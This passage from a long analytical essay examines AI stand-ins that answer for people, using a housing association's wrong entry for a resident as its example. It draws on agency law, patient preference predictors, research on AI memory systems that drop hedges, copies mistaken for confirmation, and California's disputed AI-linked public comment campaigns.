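In other cases the limits are unclear from the start. Sweeney imagines Bill sending John to vote for him at a council meeting, where John starts a fight. Everyone understands that Bill is responsible for the vote and not for the fight, although nobody wrote this down. Even precise instructions can fail to cover what happens, for example if Bill's candidate withdraws or turns out to be a fraud just before the vote. Sweeney calls it an epistemic gap when a proxy doesn't know what the person would do, and doubts that telling a stand-in to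 do nothing in such cases would solve the problem. The gaps are so common that the stand-in would become much less useful, and doing nothing can also cause harm. This objection is stronger for an election with a deadline than for Ruth's survey, where the stand-in could say it doesn't know and the association could ask Ruth.

The third premise relies on silence. DeMott explains that a principal does not consent to an unauthorised act merely by learning of it and saying nothing, even if she knows all the facts. Courts can infer consent from further facts, such as past dealings that gave the other side reason to read silence as approval, or the principal's decision to keep the benefits of the act. South African law is stricter and accepts conduct as ratification only if no other interpretation is reasonable. Under a separate rule in the American Law Institute's text, a person can be liable if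 she knows that others wrongly believe someone is acting for her, and that they may rely on that belief, but takes no reasonable steps to correct them.

That rule might apply to Ruth if she had read the page and ignored it. But the page only gives her the chance to find out, and the more a stand-in says, the less likely she is to check all of it. Habermolt, the deliberation website, had about 15 opinions for every agent by May 2026. A user who objects to none of hers may agree with them all or may never have looked. Even if she reads and approves them, that doesn't prove she agrees, since people in experiments have endorsed answers that researchers had secretly altered.

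The association also has a fair complaint. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see how things turn out before deciding whether to be bound. If Ruth could disown her stand-in's answers whenever they became inconvenient, the association could not plan anything. That is a good reason to let a completed vote stand, but a poor one for continuing to use the entry after Ruth has told the association it is wrong.

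### Whether human representatives are any different

A defender of stand-ins can reply that human representatives also bind people to decisions they didn't individually approve. People sign powers of attorney without foreseeing every decision. Members of parliament vote on matters that no candidate mentioned at the election, and few investors read how their fund manager voted. If this is acceptable, it seems unfair to demand that Ruth approve every answer.

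The reply is right that authority does not require approval of each act. But when a member of parliament votes for a bill, nobody writes "supports the bill" beside the name of every constituent. Authority to act for Ruth can commit her to a vote or a contract, but it doesn't determine whether she dislikes concerts. The word "position" in the association's conclusion could mean either a commitment or an opinion. If the three premises were true, they could justify counting a no vote from Flat 14, but they could not establish what Ruth thinks. The association needs evidence of that, because its entry is presented as a record of her opinion and it will rely on that opinion when it plans the film nights.

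Under the American Law Institute's rules, a human agent must also be loyal to the principal, act only within the agent's actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. A program owes no such duties. When a stand-in does something harmful, Sweeney expects people to blame the person it represents, because that person chose to use it. She also suspects that some employers might encourage staff to use AI proxies so that there is always an employee to blame.

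Bonagiri and colleagues identify four gaps that open up when an AI system acts in someone's name:

- **Source:** the recipient may not know whether the person, the system, or someone using the system produced the message. The association's entry does not show that software answered for Flat 14.
- **Authorisation:** the system may stay within a broad permission but do something the person would not have endorsed. Ruth's ticked box covers consultations, but she would have rejected this answer.
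- **Interpretation:** others may attribute the system's tone or decision to the person. Ruth's neighbours may decide that she is hostile to evening events and stop inviting her.
- **Liability:** the provider, the organisation using the system and the user may each blame the others. The software company can point to Ruth's settings, the association to the software, and Ruth to both.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Labelling the answer as AI-generated would show where it came from, but Ruth would still not have endorsed it. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that the more closely a stand-in imitates someone, the more useful it becomes and the more likely people are to mistake its output for that person's endorsement. They propose limiting each permission to a stated purpose and letting the person inspect and withdraw it. Maya's twin could draft her emails, for example, but would need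 separate authorisation to accept a contract. The researchers do not test whether people would manage such permissions any more carefully than Ruth managed her box.

### When the patient can no longer answer

The association can always ask Ruth, but a doctor cannot ask an unconscious patient and may have to decide quickly whether to continue life support. An agent's actual authority normally ends when the principal loses the capacity to act, but under the American Law Institute's rules, a written document can keep that authority in force or make it take effect at that point. Often a relative acts as the patient's surrogate and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

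Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys and a patient's demographic characteristics to estimate what the patient wanted. Critics objected that this did not respect the patient as an individual, the same problem that stereotyped guesses raise outside medicine. Rid, Wendler and others then proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's own writing, health records and interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), although nobody has yet built and tested the full system.

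Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worry that a model fine-tuned to speak for a patient would only appear to do so. Fine-tuning might teach it her favourite phrases while its answers about treatment still reflected the most common view in its original training text. Her family could then mistake that view for hers. They also argue that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding her reasons, and that only another autonomous being can fully do so. On this view, even a perfectly accurate predictor would not fully respect her autonomy.

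Earp and colleagues regard the fallback to common opinion as a technical problem. Developers can choose fine-tuning methods that give the patient's own data more influence, and experiments would show how well this works. They also doubt that a predictor must understand a patient's reasons to be useful. It might find an old email in which a man said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke, unable to communicate, and his family could judge how much weight to give it. When such an email exists, this is a good answer to the worry about mere appearance, but the family has much less to check when the prediction is based only on a general picture of the patient.

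The two sides also disagree about who would actually decide. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and to advise human surrogates, who would remain responsible. Starke and Jox expect that surrogates could not realistically overrule the predictor if it proved more accurate than they were. An anonymous reviewer of Earp and colleagues' paper also feared that families would feel obliged to use the tool even if it were optional. Earp and colleagues accept this risk and recommend small, controlled trials first.

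A predictor should be compared with the surrogates who decide now. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed surrogates' accuracy in 2006, and *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the evidence. The 16 studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical situations in total, such as a coma after a stroke. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator, and surrogates separately predicted their choices. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Real emergencies may differ, but researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient which treatments they would want.

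Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' wishes no more accurately than those assigned by law, and discussing those wishes beforehand did not significantly help. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. A patient who names her sister as surrogate gives her authority without making her a better judge of what the patient wants. People may still have good reasons to choose a surrogate they trust, and the same could be true of choosing a predictor.

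Starke and Jox have since helped to develop a prototype predictor that was up to 70.6% accurate, using different methods from the proposed language model. That is close enough to the surrogates' 68% that differences between the patients and questions could explain the gap. Earp and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues to suggest that a system based on interviews might reach about 85%. But that figure is adjusted for people's inconsistency in their own answers, while the surrogates' 68% is not, and the study's questions were not about medical treatment.

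It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to follow a patient's deeper values instead of the choice she would have made. For example, a patient might receive a drip that she would have refused because she feared needles. This makes the predictor partly a trustee, and its output could differ from what the patient would have said. Similarly, in one study cited in the research on life-story narratives, 78% of human surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

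An incapacitated patient cannot review what a surrogate or a predictor decides for her, so her silence is not evidence that she agrees. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that would let her review the predictions while she is still well. The predictor could fill in an advance directive, a document setting out the treatment she would want, and she could correct it before approving it. Doctors would then be following her own decision, provided she had read the form carefully.

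## How a guess becomes an official record

Even if Ruth's stand-in had no authority to answer for her, the association still has its line about Flat 14. How much harm that line does depends on how people use it. A record is entrenched when three conditions hold:

1. A person or a system has stored it.
2. Its label presents it as the represented person's own position.
3. Later users start from it by default, so contrary evidence, including the person's own word, has to overcome it.

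Ruth's entry met the first two conditions as soon as the association filed it. It meets the third once the events officer relies on it for the film nights instead of asking her. If Ruth then writes that she would love a film night, and he replies that according to the file she opposes evening events, she has to prove what she thinks.

### Four cases that look similar

Suppose the caretaker once asked the stand-in whether Ruth minded early deliveries. It wrongly guessed that she did, so he came at ten. He wrote nothing down. Ruth spent the morning waiting, but this one-off error does not meet the first condition.

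Ordinary profiling fails the second condition. Ruth's electricity supplier might file her under "over 70, probably prefers paper bills" and post her bills accordingly. The supplier stores a stereotyped guess and acts on it, but presents it as a prediction about a type of customer. When Ruth rings to ask for emails instead, nobody tells her that this contradicts her stated preference. Renaming the column from "predicted" to "preference" would be enough to remove this distinction between a guess and a stated preference.

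Impersonation can meet all three conditions. If a neighbour who hates music wrote to the association against the concerts and signed the letter "Ruth", the entry could become just as entrenched. But he wouldn't be guessing her view, and might know that she wanted the concerts. To correct the entry, Ruth would have to show who wrote the letter. With the stand-in, everyone may agree on who sent the answer and still be wrong about what she thinks.

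An outdated preference can also become entrenched. Suppose Ruth really had opposed concerts four years ago, while she was nursing a sick husband, and had told the association so. The entry was accurate when the association made it, so it needs an update, not a correction. *HabitusMem* (2026), which proposes a format for AI memory, makes the same distinction and adds that a request to stop using information doesn't necessarily mean the information is false. Old entries can influence a system even after it has the new one. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asked for material on Indian classical music. The agent recommended suitable resources but still tied its answer to the user's former interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms.

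### How the doubt disappears from Ruth's entry

Suppose Ruth's stand-in first wrote, "Probably opposes evening concerts. Low confidence, inferred from age." The association had asked for one line per flat, so the stand-in sent "likely opposes evening concerts". The word "likely" still expressed some doubt, but a reader could no longer tell that the answer was based on her age.

The association's software then sorted the replies into For, Against and No Reply. It had no column for "likely", so it put Flat 14 under Against, and the summary for the committee listed it as "opposes". Finally, a clerk copied the results into the residents' database, entering "opposes" in its only field for views on evening events, which was designed for use in more than one survey.

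Nobody in this sequence lied, and each version is a tolerable summary of the one before. But the final entry goes much further than the original note. It has no date, reason or sign of doubt, and it is no longer limited to concerts. A manager who compared the database only with the committee's summary would find that they matched.

Assuming a careful first note is also optimistic. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, cites research in which models used few hedges because they favoured a helpful, decisive tone. In another study it cites, models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. A stand-in might therefore have written "opposes" in the first note, without expressing any doubt.

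### What AI systems leave out when they rewrite

Summaries of scientific research show a similar loss. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Extending a finding about one group of patients to patients in general is the same kind of mistake the clerk made in turning concerts into evening events.

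*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system records as fact that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and a later step gives her access she has no right to. An ordinary check for factual errors would pass this memory, because the memory keeps the claim and leaves out only that it was hearsay.

Kwon tried ten such pieces of hearsay on mem0, a memory system for AI agents. Two produced no memory, and Kwon's checking program flagged five of the other eight. Given "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", mem0 recorded the rumour as fact and added a date, storing that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". This was a single run on a few invented sources, and the program also mistakenly flagged one of five memories from confident sources. The test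 shows that the loss happens in working software, but not how often.

How a memory misleads seems to depend heavily on the kind of source. Kwon examined 20 misleading memories that a model had drawn from conversations deliberately filled with hearsay. In 11 of them, the model had dropped a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim, though the amount of hearsay probably inflated this figure. Among 29 misleading memories drawn from business emails, only two had this fault. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. One said "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", although the email only asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could produce a report. Kwon was also the only person who labelled the emails and, on a blind second pass over 40 of them, gave the same label only 70% of the time. The difference between the two sources is large enough to remain despite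 some of this error, but the exact rates are unreliable.

The email result may matter more for Ruth than the lost rumours do. It suggests that a system can make a new guess when it is only meant to summarise. If the association's software read Ruth's two emails about maintenance and noted "dislikes disturbance", no earlier draft would show that this was a guess, because it would first appear in that note.

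A second model does not reliably catch these losses. Kwon tested whether two Claude models could identify stored memories that would mislead a later reader. On 44 real memories, Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had marked as misleading, and the more capable Sonnet 5 missed 10. In their explanations, the models often wrote that the memory had kept the "core fact". A housing manager could easily make the same judgement about Flat 14, since "opposes" keeps the core of "likely opposes".

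Kwon's own program, which compares a memory with its source mainly using word lists, caught 19 of the 20, though about one in four of its alarms was false. It caught only 29% of the cases in a test written to avoid its lists. English has fairly few ways to say "not", but so many ways to express doubt that a list will always miss some.

### Notes and transcripts that misreport people

Ruth never spoke to the association about concerts. But a record can attribute to people things they never said even when they took part in the conversation. Social workers described such errors to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, for its 2026 report on AI transcription tools in social care, *Scribe and prejudice?* In one case, an AI summary indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had not mentioned any. These accounts come from interviews, so they show that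 such errors can happen but not how often.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a 2023 version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a condition that makes it harder to produce speech. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers found that 38% of these inventions contained something plainly harmful, such as violent content or a false statement about a person. Inventions were more common when a recording contained long stretches without speech, as recordings of people with aphasia often do. Later versions may make fewer such errors. Still, a 1% error rate is low enough that a doctor or social worker might stop checking, and an invented sentence looks exactly like the real ones around it.

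Human record keepers make errors of this kind too. In *Testifying while Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) played recorded sentences of African American English to 27 Philadelphia court reporters, who produce the official transcripts of hearings. Their certification required at least 95% accuracy, but they made errors in about two in five sentences. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did what, when or where. The reporters heard isolated sentences, so they might do better with the context of a real hearing.

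The court reporters' certification had not tested them on this dialect, so it did not reveal the problem. Similarly, a stand-in's good average score can hide poor performance for some groups. A transcript also has more authority than a neighbour's recollection, because a witness who disputes it is contradicting what appear to be her own words. Ruth would be in the same position if she disputed her entry, although it is based on far less evidence, because the court reporters had at least heard somebody speak.

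### The California air-quality comments

In June 2025, a Californian regulator received more than 20,000 comments under the names of local people, at least some of whom said they knew nothing about the comments. These were campaign texts, not an AI system's guesses about what each person thought, but the case shows how easily words enter a public record under someone's name and how little an agency can find out afterwards.

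The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its board was considering two rules that would have charged manufacturers fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Items on its agenda usually attract a handful of comments, but these rules drew 20,000 objections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the objections came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

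Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. They may be right, but the board was also under other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, according to the newspaper's report in Government Technology, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. About 250 people also joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents among them were worried about costs.

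Staff had reasons to distrust the emails. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The agency wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, or roughly 175 according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about one.

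The replies do not show that three in five of the comments were false. People who discover a forged letter may be more likely to answer than people who sent a real one, or they may mistake the agency's enquiry for a scam and ignore it. Even if all five replies were accurate, the number of false comments among the 172 could be anywhere from 3 to 170. The agency said that it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

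CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied that AI had written the letters in this campaign, though he said clients were using the tool for other campaigns. He also suggested that the three people might have forgotten sending the emails, which is possible, since a ready-made email is easy to send and forget. But he declined to explain how the comments were generated or how the company had found and contacted the senders, citing confidentiality agreements. The agency therefore had the names and the texts, but any evidence connecting them was with CiviClick, which would not share it.

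In a similar dispute around San Francisco, a business-backed group called the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to send emails to board members of the Bay Area's air regulator. A group that monitors the energy industry obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). The San Francisco Chronicle found that at least ten had been sent in people's names without their consent. "This was forged," said one of those people, Anthony Clewis. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, campaigns for the pollution rules that the emails opposed, but the Chronicle made the finding about consent. The coalition denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

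Twenty-two Californian politicians asked the state's attorney general to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. A state law signed on 30 September 2026 also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person contacted a government agency (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). If CiviClick's denial is true, this ban would not have covered its letters even if all 20,000 had been forged. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it made public participation harder without doing much about fraud, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

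The Californian comments meet the first two conditions for entrenchment, because the agencies stored them and they appeared under people's names as their positions. Nobody has shown that they meet the third, which would require an official to look up Anthony Clewis before some later decision, find the letter, and take it as his view. Public comments normally concern one proposal, which offers some protection against this. Ruth has no such protection, because a residents' database is meant to keep information for later use.

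### Storing what Ruth said apart from what software inferred

The most direct remedy at this stage is to use separate fields for what a person said and what somebody inferred, and to store the provenance of each, meaning who said or inferred it, when, and from what. Several designs for AI memory already contain parts of this. *QUMem* (2026) keeps facts about a user's experiences and behaviour, recorded without drawing wider conclusions, in a different store from preferences. *HabitusMem* attaches evidence, a scope and a status to each claim. *MemSyco-Bench* recommends marking old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or merely historical. Ruth's entry could look like this:

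| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Said | Nothing about concerts or other evening events |
| Inferred | May oppose evening concerts in the courtyard |
| Source | Her AI stand-in, from her age, address and two emails about maintenance |
| Date | 14 April 2026 |
| Confidence | Low |
| Applies to | The courtyard concerts only |
| Expires | When the consultation on the concerts closes |
| Status | Not confirmed by Ruth |

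An events officer who found this record in the autumn would see that the guess had expired and had never covered film nights. If Ruth wrote in, the association could put "wants the concerts, objects to locking the gate at nine" under "Said" and mark the guess as contradicted, so it would not have to decide which of two apparent statements by Ruth to believe.

Some experimental evidence suggests that labels help keep the doubt attached to a claim. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the source and degree of certainty in labelled fields and the other with the same words in brackets after the claim. A model then had to summarize each claim together with seven other notes in 25 words or fewer, or 12 in a harder version. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30% of the labelled claims and 14% of the bracketed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and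 41%. Kwon published a prediction, repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims, and found almost the same difference. Lengthening the bracketed version made no clear difference, so the labels did not work simply by making the note longer.

These rates are low partly because they count a claim as a failure when the model dropped it altogether. For a guess about Ruth, that would be a good result, because the association would have to ask her. The dangerous outcome is a claim that survives as bare fact. In the 25-word version with Haiku, this happened to 11% of the labelled claims and 28% of the bracketed ones. Among the claims that survived, about 80% of the labelled ones were still marked as uncertain, compared with about 43% of the bracketed ones. The word limits were severe, and Kwon found only a small difference when the model had more room. Each model also scored its own compressed notes,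 although Kwon read 50 results and found a difference in the same direction.

Putting the doubt back afterwards seems less reliable. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model restore the doubt that its notes had lost. It repaired eight of ten notes, but the repairs changed none of the final verdicts on the stored memories. The model had put the doubt in brackets in four of the repaired notes, and the next round of compression removed it from all four. It had used a labelled line in the other four, and three of those lines survived. Eight notes are too few to prove much, but Kwon got the idea for the larger test from them. Repeated rewriting would probably remove labelled fields too. If a second compression were as severe as the first and independent of it, the 56% for Sonnet would fall to about 31%.

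Labelled fields also let a simple program reject an entry that has no source, or one marked "certain" when the source text says "perhaps". Checking that no inference has ended up under "Said" is much harder. Kwon built a separate detector for claims that a source did not contain, and tested it on the misleading memories from business emails. It caught 8 of the 27 wrong, invented or inferred claims and raised 6 false alarms. The association could avoid most of this problem by allowing only exact quotations under "Said", each with a link to the message it came from. A program could then search Ruth's emails for the words and reject any sentence she never wrote, though it would not catch quotations taken out of context.

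Some weaknesses would remain. The word "low" under "Confidence" comes from the same kind of system that made the guess, and the confidence models report is often too high. *HabitusMem* warns that its entries express belief in words, not as measured probabilities, and that the evidence listed in an entry is not new evidence. A later model that reads both Ruth's maintenance emails and an entry that cites them should not count them as two separate reasons to think she opposes the concerts.

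A single source field also works badly when sources disagree. Three of the six claims on which Kwon's labelled format did worst had sources that contradicted each other. If Ruth's daughter said her mother loved concerts and a neighbour said she hated them, the entry would need room for both. Kwon suggests allowing more than one source but has not tested this.

Detailed provenance also reduces residents' privacy. An entry that shows how a guess was made has to keep the personal facts behind it, and anyone with access to the database would learn that the association uses software to draw conclusions from residents' ages. Deleting the guess when it expires would limit this, but would also remove the evidence that Ruth might need for a complaint.

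Expiry dates also bring back some of the work that stand-ins were supposed to save. With 60 flats and ten consultations a year, the association could have 600 guesses a year to delete, confirm or replace. Asking residents about all of them would be tedious, and a busy committee might let the guesses stand indefinitely by setting no expiry date.

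## How a wrong record affects later decisions

Suppose the committee sets no expiry date, so "opposes evening events" is still in the residents' database when the association plans its autumn programme. The entry can now affect Ruth by four routes:

- **Direct reuse:** the events officer doesn't invite anyone listed as opposed to film nights, so Ruth hears nothing about them.
- **New inferences:** software reads the entry and adds "sensitive to noise" to her file, and the lettings team offers her a flat in a quieter block.
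- **Copies mistaken for confirmation:** other departments copy the entry, and a manager who checks it finds several records that agree.
- **Feedback:** the association leaves Ruth off the committee that plans the concerts, so it never sees her do anything that would contradict the entry.

Deleting the original entry would restore her invitations to film nights, but the phrase "sensitive to noise", the copies and the list of committee members would remain.

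### Using the entry again

The events officer's rule is sensible if the entries are right, since people who dislike film nights don't want letters about them. Some instructions for AI assistants encourage the reuse of stored information more strongly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an assistant always to look for ways to connect a request to what it knows about the user. The assistant may omit a memory only if it is completely unrelated and using it would mislead. The prompt was written for research rather than for a product, and a milder version in the same work asks the assistant to use its judgement.

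Organisations also share records. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine an insurer using the clinic's model of Diego to estimate whether he will keep to his treatment. The clinic's staff might remember that they had filled gaps in the model with "patients like Diego", but the insurer's staff would have no reason to suspect it.

Reusing a stand-in's guess changes how errors are distributed, but not their average number. Suppose the stand-in's guesses are wrong 25% of the time, and the association makes eight decisions that depend on whether Ruth likes evening events. If it gets a fresh, independent guess for each decision, it should expect 8 × 0.25 = 2 errors. If it stores one guess and uses it eight times, it has a 25% chance of eight errors and a 75% chance of none, which also averages two.

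| | Eight independent guesses | One guess used eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no errors | 10% | 75% |
| Chance of five or more errors | 2.7% | 25% |
| Chance that all eight are wrong | 0.0015% | 25% |

Across 60 flats, both methods produce about 120 errors. With independent guesses, most residents have one to three errors, while with stored guesses about 15 residents have eight each and the other 45 have none. A manager who looked only at the average error rate would see no difference, and most residents would be better off with stored guesses. But independent guesses would contradict one another, which might prompt somebody to ask Ruth.

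Fresh guesses from one model are not independent. A model that reads the same age, address and two emails will probably make the same stereotyped guess each time. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Switching to another company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

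Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that models may fail together because some questions are hard, even if the models don't depend on one another. This is a fair point about the models, but it doesn't make their guesses about Ruth more reliable. She is hard to predict from her age and two emails, so anyone who guesses from those facts alone is likely to be wrong.

The 25% average could hide many people like her. Suppose the model is wrong 90% of the time about a fifth of residents, because their views are unusual for their group, and 8.75% of the time about everyone else. The average is still 25%, but the model would have a 43% chance of being wrong about a resident in the unusual fifth all eight times, even if it made a fresh guess for each decision. If the council and the local arts centre use the same model, they may leave out the same people. *Monoculture Robust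 Learning* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still make society worse off, because its failures coincide.

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI assistant would notice false entries in its records when it used them. The assistant answered questions about long conversations containing text and images. The researchers chose questions it had answered correctly, then planted errors in the records it relied on. One kind of error, a distortion, replaced the right information with something plausible but wrong. For comparison, they also made harmless edits that only reordered a record's sentences, because rerunning a conversation can itself change the answers.

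The 133 distortions led to wrong answers 45% of the time, compared with 2% for the harmless edits. In 97% of those wrong answers, the assistant cited the distorted record as its evidence. Distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other record contained the right information, and by 10 points when there was other evidence. Ruth's file contains nothing else about evening events, so the assistant would have no other record to check a mistake against.

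When the researchers didn't tell the assistant that its answer was wrong, it also found no problem in two thirds of the distortion cases, because the answer matched its records. The researchers used a model with 30 billion parameters and planted one error at a time. The facts they tested had been stated in the conversation, so a system could recover them by rereading the original. But Ruth's emails never mentioned concerts, so rereading them would not reveal her view.

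### Drawing new conclusions from the entry

The offer of a quieter flat is well meant, and the letter may puzzle Ruth enough that she asks why the association sent it and discovers the error. But if she simply declines, a clerk may record the refusal and leave "sensitive to noise" in her record.

Some memory systems are designed to draw further conclusions about a user. In an example from *HabitusMem*, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. The system infers from past orders that the user prefers mid-priced reds of a certain style, and chooses accordingly. This is useful when a person has a real history of choices. In Ruth's case, the software would be basing a new inference on its own earlier one.

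As the system rewrites its summaries, old guesses can become hard to tell from new evidence. *KVUse* (2026), a memory design for recommendation systems, includes an example prompt that gives a model the user's current profile and latest activity. The model is to write one coherent paragraph without mentioning the update, the previous profile or the passage of time. A reader cannot tell which statements in that paragraph rest on recent activity and which the model carried over. A wrong guess about someone's taste in books does little harm, but if the association summarised residents in the same way, a guess from April would look like a current observation in October.

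*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can persist after the entry that introduced it is deleted. The paper studies AI agents that store lessons from their own attempts at tasks such as online shopping. A faulty lesson changes what an agent does, and the agent logs its actions. When it later draws new lessons from that log, it can reproduce the error. Similarly, deleting "opposes evening events" from Ruth's file would leave "sensitive to noise" in place.

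Their evidence suggests that errors reproduce in this way. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons drawn from logs influenced by a poor lesson were more often poor, by up to 55 percentage points. But they counted a lesson as poor if the agent succeeded noticeably less often when it had retrieved it, which could happen simply because the agent retrieved that lesson for harder tasks. They also don't have the number of lessons in each group, and they say the figures don't establish a cause.

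The same researchers have better evidence on whether agents should store such conclusions at all. In four settings, they compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that wrote guidance for each task and then discarded it. The agents that discarded their guidance did better in all four. The largest gain in success rate was from 26.7% to 54.7%, and the smallest was from 92.7% to 96.0%. These tasks had clear right outcomes and did not involve anyone's preferences.

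The association could apply the same idea by keeping Ruth's emails and having its software reinterpret them for each decision. The software would probably repeat its stereotyped guess, but it could take account of anything Ruth had said since. However, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou acknowledge that the logs can still pass on an error. The association's log would still show that Ruth attended no film nights for a year.

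### Counting copies as confirmation

The lettings team, the repairs contractor and the council now each have a copy of Ruth's entry. A manager might reasonably check whether the entry is reliable by comparing the three records, which agree because they are all copies of it.

Suppose the manager starts with even odds on whether Ruth opposes evening events, and the stand-in is right 75% of the time. Its answer is then three times as likely to be "opposes" if she does oppose them as if she doesn't. One report moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. If the manager treats the three copies as independent reports, the calculation becomes

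*1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the odds are 27:1 and the probability is 27 ÷ 28, or about 96%*.

The correct figure is still 75%, because the second and third copies would exist whether or not the stand-in's guess was right.

Reports can also overlap without being exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, name agent memory as one place where this happens. They give a formula from earlier research for how many independent reports *k* overlapping ones are worth:

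*k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)*,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally variable. Three exact copies, with ρ = 1, are worth one report. With ρ = 0.5, three reports are worth one and a half. For the ten agents running on the same model, whose errors had a correlation of about 0.68, the formula gives the figure of 1.4.

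In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models mistake copies for confirmation. They showed four models claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or several word-for-word reprints from different invented outlets. With a single report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three reprints, the rates rose to 71% and 90%. Five or ten copies persuaded both models less than three did, so they were not simply adding up reports.

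Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, so copies of the report could raise that rate only a little. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after a single report and 76% with copies, a difference that could be due to chance. It accepted none when a note explained that all the reports came from the same wire story, but the same note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. A capable model can therefore use information about where reports came from, if the association has kept it.

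The models accepted true claims about the invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because they had no other information about these people. They accepted false claims about well-known facts less often. Few models will have any information about Ruth beyond her file, so she is in much the same position as an invented person. Acceptance also depended on how varied the sources appeared. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Copies in three organisations' files may therefore be more persuasive than three copies in one organisation's file.

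Other research suggests that not all models have this weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than the effect of a single message would predict. But Ruth's records are unlikely to remain exact repetitions. One department might write "opposes evening events", another "noise-sensitive tenant" and a third "prefers a quiet life".

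Such rewording also makes copies harder to remove. In a test on real news articles with inserted claims, Metales and colleagues gave the language model phi4 only one report from each group of copies. This cut the share of false claims it accepted from 57–67% to 9%. However, their check for similar text found none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded, and it failed in the same way on rewordings by two other models. Checking whether a report added any new names worked better, but that would be little use for a three-word entry about one person.

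Telling a model to count each source only once can also backfire, because reports from the same source may each add new information. For example, two neighbours who met Ruth at the same residents' meeting may give overlapping accounts of her, but one may have heard her mention her old job. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on four models, using artificial problems whose correct probabilities they could calculate exactly. It brought Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to the right answer when the reports from a source were pure copies, but moved it further away when each report added new information. In the second case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers got worse.

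### When the record changes what Ruth is offered

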